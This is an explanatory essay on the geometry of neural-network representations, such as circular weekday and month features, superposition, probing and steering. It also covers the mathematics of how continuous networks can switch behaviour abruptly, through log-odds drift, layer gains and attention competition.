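# Representation Geometry and Abrupt Behaviour Switches in Neural Networks

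## Representations, manifolds and abrupt changes of behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. To turn an input into an output, the trained network computes several intermediate lists of numbers, called representations or activations. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so researchers can study which inputs land near one another and what shapes the points form. For many concepts the shapes are simple, such as straight lines, or curves and curved surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds.

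Networks can also change their behaviour suddenly. A language model may answer a question quite differently once a line or two is added to the prompt. The geometry of its internal representations might help users predict such a switch, and so might a survey of the other networks that the same training could have produced.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a learned list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every layer adds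 its output to the stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones: a head compares the current position with itself and everything before it, assigns weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. The feed-forward block then works on each position alone. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

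$$\tilde{x}_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = \tilde{x}_i^{l} + g(\tilde{x}_i^{l} W_{in}^{l})\, W_{out}^{l}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $a$ stands for the attention weights, $g$ for the non-linear function and each $W$ for a learned matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. Only the final position has access to the whole prompt, so the stream at that position determines the next token.

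The prediction takes shape gradually across the layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a small translator for each layer of eight open models to turn the unfinished stream into a guess at the final output. The eventual token ranked first at about 20 per cent of positions in the earliest layers, and this share rose to 35 per cent over roughly the first fifth of the network. Most of the remaining layers narrowed down the candidates, so an edit to an early layer is followed by far more computation than an edit to a late one.

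### Features, directions and manifolds

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes and uses, such as a weekday or a count. Researchers have also used the term for other things, including individual neurons, directions and parts of circuits (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and affects behaviour connected with that concept.

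The simplest such structure is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, and the distance along it represents how strongly the concept is present. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris".

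Weekdays fit this scheme badly. If the seven days sat along one line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the days in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie around a circle in calendar order. They call a feature truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle meets this condition because a point's horizontal coordinate restricts its vertical coordinate to at most two values.

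A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, the way a short stretch of a circle looks like a straight line. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The weekday circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within a space of thousands of dimensions.

Curvature measures how much the direction of travel turns per unit of distance. It is zero on a straight line and $1/r$ on a circle of radius $r$. On a curved manifold, the shortest path between two points through the surrounding space leaves the manifold. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 along the arc and 1.95 in a straight line. The midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre, so it is far from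 every day.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists similar shapes for other concepts: smooth curves for historical years and for the number of characters in a line of text, and surfaces on which colours vary by hue, saturation and lightness.

Attempts to estimate the intrinsic dimension of all of a model's activations have been less successful. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives estimates of 5 to 38, though each activation consists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, whereas the usual estimators report a rise in the early layers. These estimators also greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. The low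 estimates are therefore at best weak evidence that activations occupy only a small part of their space.

### Probes and steering

One of the two basic tools for testing a proposed shape is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to recover a property from activations. To find the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues numbered the days $\alpha = 0, \dots, 6$, reduced each activation to the five directions of greatest variation, and fitted a linear map from those five coordinates to the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

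Steering tests whether the model uses a representation. The experimenter edits the activation while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, and observes how the output changes. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. On questions such as which day is two days from Monday, this edit in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

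The path of the edit also matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from one day to another. Steering along the fitted curve moved probability through the days in between, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days, as one might expect from a path that passes so near the centre.

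The smooth result depends on which layer is edited. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, followed the same kind of curve at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, barely moving near each weekday and changing quickly in between. They found seven of these stable regions, where moving the activation hardly affects the output, and concluded that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Both teams drew their curve through only seven points, so the arcs between the days were interpolated.

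The dispute depends on the distinction between in-distribution data, which resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which differ from them systematically. An activation is likewise in-distribution if ordinary text would produce it. When Gupta and colleagues ran web text through the model, the surrounding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters, with few in the arcs between them. A steering experiment that stops halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday may therefore test the model on an activation that ordinary text rarely produces.

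Geometry in the activations can be real and matter to the output without revealing how the model computes that output. A circle, for example, does not mean that the model calculates by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The input month is represented on a circle, and the answer is too in late layers, but the addition in between does not depend on either circle.

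### What counts as abrupt

Much of the work on sudden switches uses in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or facts in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Suppose a prompt gives more and more examples of an invented calendar in which Thursday follows Monday. At some point the model's answer to "What day follows Monday?" changes from Tuesday to Thursday. The natural scale for this change is the log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 12, 50 and 88 per cent. If Tuesday and Thursday are the only answers with appreciable probability, the log-odds of Thursday are its logit minus Tuesday's. The transition point is the amount of context, or of steering, at which the two answers are equally likely.

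Three things can look like a sudden switch on a graph. One is a true discontinuity, where the output jumps by a fixed amount however small the change in the input. Networks rarely have these because, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, nearly all architectures consist of Lipschitz layers, meaning there is a constant $L$ such that two inputs a distance $d$ apart give outputs at most $Ld$ apart. The exceptions involve a discrete choice inside the network, such as a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

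Another is a steep but continuous change. The Lipschitz property allows this because $L$ can be very large, especially when each layer amplifies differences in its input. With $L = 1{,}000$, a shift of 0.001 in an activation can change the output by up to 1. The steps that Gupta and colleagues saw between weekdays are of this sort.

Coarse measurement can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Values inside the network vary continuously, but a user sees discrete tokens. Software that always picks the most probable token will change its answer from Tuesday to Thursday when Thursday's probability rises from 49 to 51 per cent, even though the model has barely changed. Scoring answers only as right or wrong has the same effect, as does testing with 10 examples and then 100, with nothing in between.

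An experimenter can often tell these cases apart by recording full probabilities and taking smaller steps. If repeatedly halving the step shrinks the largest jump towards zero, the change is continuous. This works well for steering, where steps can be arbitrarily small, but only up to a point for prompts, which can't change by less than one token. When the experimenter varies the context, "abrupt" can only mean that most of the change happens within a small part of the range tested.

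### Three kinds of transition

Researchers use the word "transition" for at least three situations, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the others.

In a context switch, the weights stay fixed while the prompt changes or an experimenter edits the activations. The invented calendar is an example. The same model shows both behaviours, and removing the added context restores the old one.

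In a training transition, a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions changes abruptly as training updates its weights. The model may do badly on a task for thousands of training steps and then master it within a few hundred. Researchers look for an order parameter, a term from physics for a measured quantity whose value shows which of the two regimes the model is in.

The remaining situation is a difference between models rather than a change over time. Several models go through the same training from different random starting points, reach the same accuracy on familiar data, and then disagree on new data. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different models, some that memorise and others that generalise. Such a divergence is abrupt because the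 models fall into separate groups instead of spreading evenly between the extremes.

### The solution space

Models that are equally accurate on their training data can still give different answers to new questions. For example, a network trained to name the day $k$ days after Monday, for $k$ from 0 to 6, could fit all seven examples in at least two ways. It could count around a seven-day cycle, or it could go down a list from Monday to Sunday and answer "Sunday" whenever the list runs out. At $k = 7$ the cycle gives Monday and the list gives Sunday. At $k = 13$ both give Sunday, so a new question may not reveal the difference.

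The solution space is the set of all weight settings $\theta$ that fit the training data about equally well, meaning that their training error $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Many of these settings implement the cycle and many others implement the list, so the training error doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on what AISI calls inductive biases, the tendencies to favour some solutions over others that come from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and similar decisions. Researchers have built a real version of this two-rule case with strings of parentheses.

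The kinds of transition can also occur together in one example. Someone who tests only a list-following model, raising $k$ one step at a time, will see correct answers up to 6 and a sudden failure at 7. The model is still following the same rule at 7, even though the failure looks like a switch in how it works. Something similar happens in practice. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 92 per cent of weekday questions and 82 per cent of month questions correctly within one cycle, and that most of its errors were on questions where the answer loops back to the start, such as two months after December.

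Such a surprise does little harm when it involves weekdays, but more when the untested case concerns safety, since a model can do well on everything its developers measured and still act unsafely in a slightly different setting. More testing helps only partly, because any test set is finite and, as Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A sign in the activations, or in the spread of solutions that training could reach, would let developers look for a switch without first finding the prompt that triggers it.

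## Theory of why features lie on curved surfaces

Using the shape of a model's activations as a warning sign requires some theory of which shapes to expect and why they form. The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues split into two claims. The first is that each concept has its own line in activation space, and the second is that a model's state is a sum of contributions from a small number of concepts. Curved features contradict only the first claim, and most theories of manifolds keep the second.

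### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to encode far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

The usual measure here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, positive or negative. Suppose concept $i$ has the unit vector $v_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, so that the activation is $x = \sum_i f_i v_i$. The dot product of $x$ with $v_1$ is $f_1$ plus a little interference from every other active concept. With 100 others active at strength 1, the interference is typically around $\sqrt{100}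 \times 0.016 = 0.16$, which is tolerable against a signal of 1. With 10,000 active, it would be around 1.6 and exceed the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

This argument doesn't require a concept to have only one direction. Engels and colleagues replace each single strength with a short list of numbers, and each direction with a small subspace almost at right angles to the others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write the activation as a sum of points, each on its own manifold, with straight lines as a special case. In a footnote, they call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope". They use this as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

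### Why one direction can be too few

Besides separating Monday from Sunday, a line limits what the next layer can extract. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can directly extract only linear functions of it. If a model stored the month as a position $z$ on a line, a linear readout $a + bz$ could rise or fall through the year, but it could not be high in summer and low in both January and December. If the months lie on a circle, a single dot product gives $\cos(\theta - \theta_{\text{July}})$, which peaks in July.

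Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, generalise this point. Suppose later layers need polynomials up to order $p$ of a value $z$ between 0 and 1. The model can make all of them linearly readable by storing $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^p$ along separate directions, plus one more coordinate that keeps the vector's length at 1. As $z$ varies, the vector then traces a curve in $p + 2$ dimensions. The argument shows only that this storage is convenient, since a feed-forward block could also compute $z^2$ from $z$ when needed.

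Comparing two quantities is also easier on a curve than on a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. They found attention heads that rotate the curve representing one count relative to the curve representing another, so that the dot product peaks when the two counts differ by a particular amount. If both counts lay on a straight line, the dot product would only multiply them, which produces no such peak.

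### How similarity can encode distance along a surface

Modell and colleagues also offer a general account of how a concept corresponds to its manifold. They define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year.

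Their basic assumption, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a continuous map $\phi$ takes each value of a feature to its own unit vector. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse map is continuous too, so the set of vectors has the same topology as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve with two ends, a circle becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

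This leaves the distances free, since a loop can be stretched or crumpled. Modell and colleagues therefore add a further assumption. For two values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, as $g(d^2)$ for some smooth function $g$ that decreases at zero. Any vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so $g(0) = 1$. For unit vectors this gives

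$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

A short step of length $d$ between values thus corresponds to a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space. The conversion factor is the same for every short step, so the length of any path along the manifold is that factor times the length of the matching path between values. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the similarity is $\cos d \approx 1 - d^2/2$, so $g'(0) = -\tfrac12$, the factor is 1, and the theorem gives the ordinary arc length. Similarity needs to track distance only at close range. Two distant values can have almost any similarity, and one can still recover their distance by measuring along the surface.

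To test this, Modell and colleagues joined each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the resulting network. For dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, route lengths correlated at 0.97 with distances in the calendar. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. Replacing each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901.

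These fits are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed. The text embeddings matched a simple distance only after being projected onto the few directions in which they varied most, and the discarded directions often also showed clear structure.

The theorem also does not specify which set of values a model uses. For weekdays it could be a continuous circle or just seven items, so Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that might produce values between the days. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", late hours shifted the weekday's activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less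 than 0.02 hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along it. If the feature consists of seven separate values, no path connects them and the theorem about path lengths does not apply. Weekdays may be a special case, because language names only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

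### Word statistics and the circle of months

Modell and colleagues assume a smooth map and work out its consequences. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape from the training text. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together. The matrix that matters is

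$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is zero when two words meet exactly as often as chance would have it, and positive when they meet more often. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Earlier work by members of the same team showed that training gives each word, as its coordinates, its entries in the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

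Karkada and colleagues then assume translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart two words lie in time or space. This assumption holds well in real text for months and historical years, and the dependence on distance is roughly exponential.

Take the twelve months, numbered $j = 0$ to 11, and suppose $M_{ij} = 2^{-d}$ for months $d$ apart, counted the shorter way round the year. The entry for neighbouring months is then ½, which means that they occur together 5/3 times as often as chance. January's row reads

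$$1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac1{32},\ \tfrac1{64},\ \tfrac1{32},\ \tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12 .$$

February's row is the same list moved one place to the right, and so on through the year. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

Now multiply the matrix by the list $\cos(30°kj)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles in a year. In the result for month $j$, the months $d$ places before and after it carry the same weight, and their two cosines add up to

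$$\cos(30°k(j-d)) + \cos(30°k(j+d)) = 2\cos(30°kd)\cos(30°kj).$$

Every term contains $\cos(30°kj)$, the original entry. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} 2^{-d}\cos(30°kd) + 2^{-6}\cos(180°k).$$

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. The values come to $\lambda_0 = 2.95$, $\lambda_1 = 1.98$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.98$, and they continue down to $\lambda_6 = 0.33$. The eigenvector for $k = 0$ is the same for every month, so it shifts all twelve together and can't tell them apart. The leading eigenvectors that do distinguish the months are the cosine and sine with $k = 1$, and they place month $j$ at

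$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\,\bigl(\cos 30°j,\ \sin 30°j\bigr),$$

which is a circle of radius 0.575. The factor of 6 comes from scaling each eigenvector to length 1. The next pair of waves goes round twice a year with an amplitude of 0.405, so the full curve wobbles as it goes round.

The same reasoning predicts other shapes for other concepts. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their curve is open. For places on a map, the leading eigenvectors are waves that vary slowly across the territory. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in large language models, although the states are unevenly spaced and fit the theory only approximately.

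The circle doesn't depend on how often the months occur together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month-to-month entry from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words in Wikipedia text, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, such as "ski", which occurs with "December" more often than with "August". In their model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion removes only 144 entries. Highly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the numbers "one" to "seventeen" were not.

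The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the measured shapes match the predicted ones. The text contains only twelve months, so the theory determines twelve points but, as with the weekdays, not what the arcs between them mean.

### Why the curve bends and ripples

The extra waves matter more when a model must distinguish many values. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts from 1 to 150 along a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. Placing 150 positions on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. Longer vectors don't help much, because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which preserves only the angle.

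A plain circle is not much better, because if 150 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are only 0.042 apart. In six dimensions, the curve can combine three circular motions that go round once, twice and three times. If each has a radius of $1/\sqrt3$, every vector still has length 1, but neighbours are 0.090 apart, more than twice as far.

As a side effect, the cosine similarity with a given point along the three-motion curve falls from 1 to −0.44 about 75 degrees away, rises to 0 at 120 degrees, and drops to −0.33 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call such rebounds ringing and found them in the model's own vectors. They reproduced ringing by compressing 150 vectors, each similar only to its near neighbours, into the five dimensions that best preserved the similarities. Ringing also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where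 each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. In three dimensions, the best curve looks like the seam of a baseball.

Ripples could therefore come from crowding or from the statistics of text, and their presence alone doesn't show which. Karkada and colleagues make the more specific prediction, because co-occurrence counts determine how large each wave should be.

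### Features that are functions

The features discussed so far take one value at a time, such as July. A model may also need to represent how likely each month is, which is a function over the whole year. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a function a feature field. Other examples are a probability distribution over places and the value of each position in a game.

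The linear field probe, introduced by Yocum and colleagues, assigns a probe vector $p(z)$ to every point $z$ of the space. The dot product $p(z) \cdot x$ gives the function's value at $z$ for the activation $x$, so each activation defines a function over the space. They proved that the shape traced by the probe vectors determines exactly which functions a model can represent in this linear way.

With months, for example, if the probe vectors form a plain circle, every available function is a single wave with one peak and one trough. The model can then represent "probably around July" but not "either January or July", because waves that peak six months apart cancel. Representing the second belief requires the ripple, which adds a wave that cycles twice a year and peaks in both months.

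Language models show some of this structure. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), probes for nine means of a normal distribution, from 300 to 700, varied smoothly from one mean to the next, as they should if they are parts of one field. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used a probe to find the functions of a value that were easiest to read from a model's activations. In Llama 2-7b's activations for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, the probe found several functions of the release year that together roughly separated the decades. Some of these functions were easier to read than the year itself.

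### Singular points and varying dimension

All these theories concern one concept at a time. The geometry of the whole vocabulary is less regular. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no singular points, which are places where a shape does not look flat up close, such as the tip of a cone or the point where two lines cross.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) looks for singular points in the table of token embeddings. On a smooth surface of dimension $D$, the number of tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token grows like $r^D$, so a log-log plot of the count against $r$ is a straight line with slope $D$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. The paper also tests for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as $r$ grows but may not rise.

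| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail looser test (small, large radius) | Median local dimension (small, large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but passing doesn't prove smoothness, and the test can't tell a true singular point from a very sharp bend. Robinson and colleagues base their broader conclusion on the local dimension, which varies greatly from token to token. Estimates of local dimension depend heavily on scale. For Llemma 7B, the median estimate is 4,096 at small radius and 11 at large radius, and *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) gives 14 or less for the same model. Schulte and Rügamer's warning about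 dimension estimates applies here.

An alternative to the single manifold is a stratified space, which consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, sorted last-layer activations for reviews, tweets and news into five groups and found that the groups needed between 2 and 16 dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B. This is weak evidence for a stratified space, partly because they fixed the number of groups in advance. They also measured dimension by counting the straight directions that capture 75 per cent of the variance, and this count can differ between groups even on one smooth surface.

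The local dimension of activations can vary even if each concept has its own curve. If an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds, its local dimension depends on how many concepts are active. For a text that involves only a month, one coordinate can vary, and adding a colour increases that number. Superposition of smooth manifolds can therefore produce a stratified space, made of parts with different dimensions.

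Singular points would matter for prompts because a token's neighbours may lie on different pieces. Near a crossing, two words equally close to a third can differ from it in unrelated ways, so swapping near-synonyms could make the model process the prompt differently. Robinson and colleagues note that several tokens that failed the looser test, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. They also proved that, under certain conditions, singular points in the set of possible prompts persist in the output of almost any transformer. If Mistral 7B's small-radius dimension is used, the conditions hold for responses of at least 97 tokens.

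Robinson and colleagues conclude from this that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers. The proof alone doesn't establish that, because it concerns the shape of the set of outputs and gives no minimum size for the difference between two outputs. The later layers are continuous and could shrink a difference or amplify it. They leave it to future work to test the conclusion directly by measuring how much answers vary with and without such tokens.

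The word "May" illustrates how context might affect this geometry. It is both a month and a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the circle that survived the deletions. They found that the arrangement of the months in a language model became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Robinson and colleagues proved that longer prompts can't permanently remove singular points from the set of all prompts, but context can still move a particular activation away from a crossing. The prompts most sensitive to a small change would then be those that leave two readings about equally likely, because adding a single word can settle which one is meant.

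## Theory of how a continuous network can switch abruptly

Although nearly every operation in a network is continuous, at least four mechanisms can turn a small change in the input, such as one extra word, into a large change in the output. One model can contain all of them, but they differ in how much warning precedes the switch and in whether undoing the input change restores the old behaviour.

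### Steady drift in the log-odds

The simplest mechanism needs no sudden change anywhere inside the network. Take the invented calendar in which Thursday follows Monday, and suppose that the log-odds of "Thursday" start at −5 and rise by 0.5 with each example. After $n$ examples, the probability is

$$p = \sigma(0.5n - 5), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The probability is 12 per cent after 6 examples, 50 per cent after 10 and 88 per cent after 14. If software always picks the most probable token, the answer changes around the tenth example.

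Many systems also divide the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At $T = 1$ the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about nine examples, and at $T = 0.1$ it takes less than one. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, derived how sensitive the output is to small changes in the network's final state. At low temperature, this sensitivity is almost zero where one token has a clear lead, but near a tie it grows like $1/T$. With only two tokens, the slope of the probability against the logit difference is $p(1-p)/T$, which peaks at $1/(4T)$.

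This kind of switch is easy to predict from the log-odds. If they are −5, −4.5 and −4 after zero, one and two examples, a straight line through them reaches zero at ten examples, although the probability of "Thursday" is still below 2 per cent after two. The forecast assumes that each further example raises the log-odds by the same amount. Researchers have fitted a belief model of roughly this form to real prompts.

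### Gains that multiply across layers

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in input, and it can be bounded using the constants of the network's parts. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives the two rules needed to compute this bound. Constants add when functions are summed and multiply when one function feeds another. A layer that adds $f(x)$ to the residual stream $x$ therefore has a constant of at most $1 + c$, where $c$ is the constant of $f$. For 32 such layers, the bound is $(1+c)^{32}$, which is about 21 for $c = 0.1$ and 431,000 for $c = 0.5$.

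*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Real prompts come from a finite vocabulary, so their embeddings are bounded. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 can therefore raise the bound tenfold.

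A large bound permits a steep switch but doesn't show that one occurs. The bound multiplies the layers' maximum stretches, so a network reaches it only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training the Pythia language models made each layer stretch small differences more but made the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. When Jones repeatedly fed a small model its own output, the step-by-step bound typically allowed differences to grow by a factor of about 20 per step, but in the chaotic runs, where differences do keep growing, the typical factor was only 1.35.

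A sharp switch also needs flat stretches on either side, and simple units can produce both. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each one the output is a linear function of the input. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

$$s(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23),$$

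which is 0 up to one third, rises with slope 3, and is 1 from two thirds onwards. If the output passes through a second identical layer, the ramp shrinks to a width of 1/9. After five layers it has a slope of 243, and inputs of 0.49 and 0.51 give outputs of 0 and 1. The function is still continuous, but on the flat parts the layers erase small differences, so someone testing inputs from 0 to 0.49 would see no sign of the coming change.

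In this toy network, the steep part is a single linear piece. Real networks have far more pieces, and a switch need not happen within just one of them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that a path between two prompts typically crosses one sharp boundary in the output while hundreds or thousands of units change sign.

### Attention as competition

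Suppose that two positions compete for an attention head's weight, that their scores differ by $d$, and that a factor $b$ sets how sharply the head distinguishes scores. The weight on the leading position is

$$\frac{e^{bd}}{e^{bd} + 1} = \sigma(bd).$$

With $b = 1$, increasing $d$ from −0.2 to 0.2 raises the weight from 45 to 55 per cent. With $b = 10$, the same increase raises it from 12 to 88 per cent, so the head passes on mostly different information. Scores are dot products of learned vectors, so training can increase $b$ by making those vectors longer.

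Long prompts move the transition point. If one position's score is $d$ higher than the scores of $k$ equal competitors, it receives half the attention weight when $bd = \ln k$. With $b = 10$, the required lead $d$ is 0.23 against 10 competitors and 0.69 against 1,000.

The same formula appears in models of associative memory, which recover a stored pattern from an incomplete cue. In a modern Hopfield network, the stored patterns $e_i$ act on the current state $x$ through the update

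$$x \to \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{b\, e_i \cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{b\, e_k \cdot x}}.$$

This is one step of attention in which each pattern supplies both the score and the content. For two patterns, +1 and −1 on a line, the update reduces to $x \to \tanh(bx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Suppose the state starts at $x = 0.2$, slightly closer to the first pattern. With $b = 0.5$, it shrinks to 0.10, then 0.05, and approaches 0, the average of the two patterns. With $b = 3$, it grows to 0.54, 0.92 and 0.99, close to full recall of the first pattern. When $b$ rises above 1, the state stops settling at the average and settles closer to one pattern.

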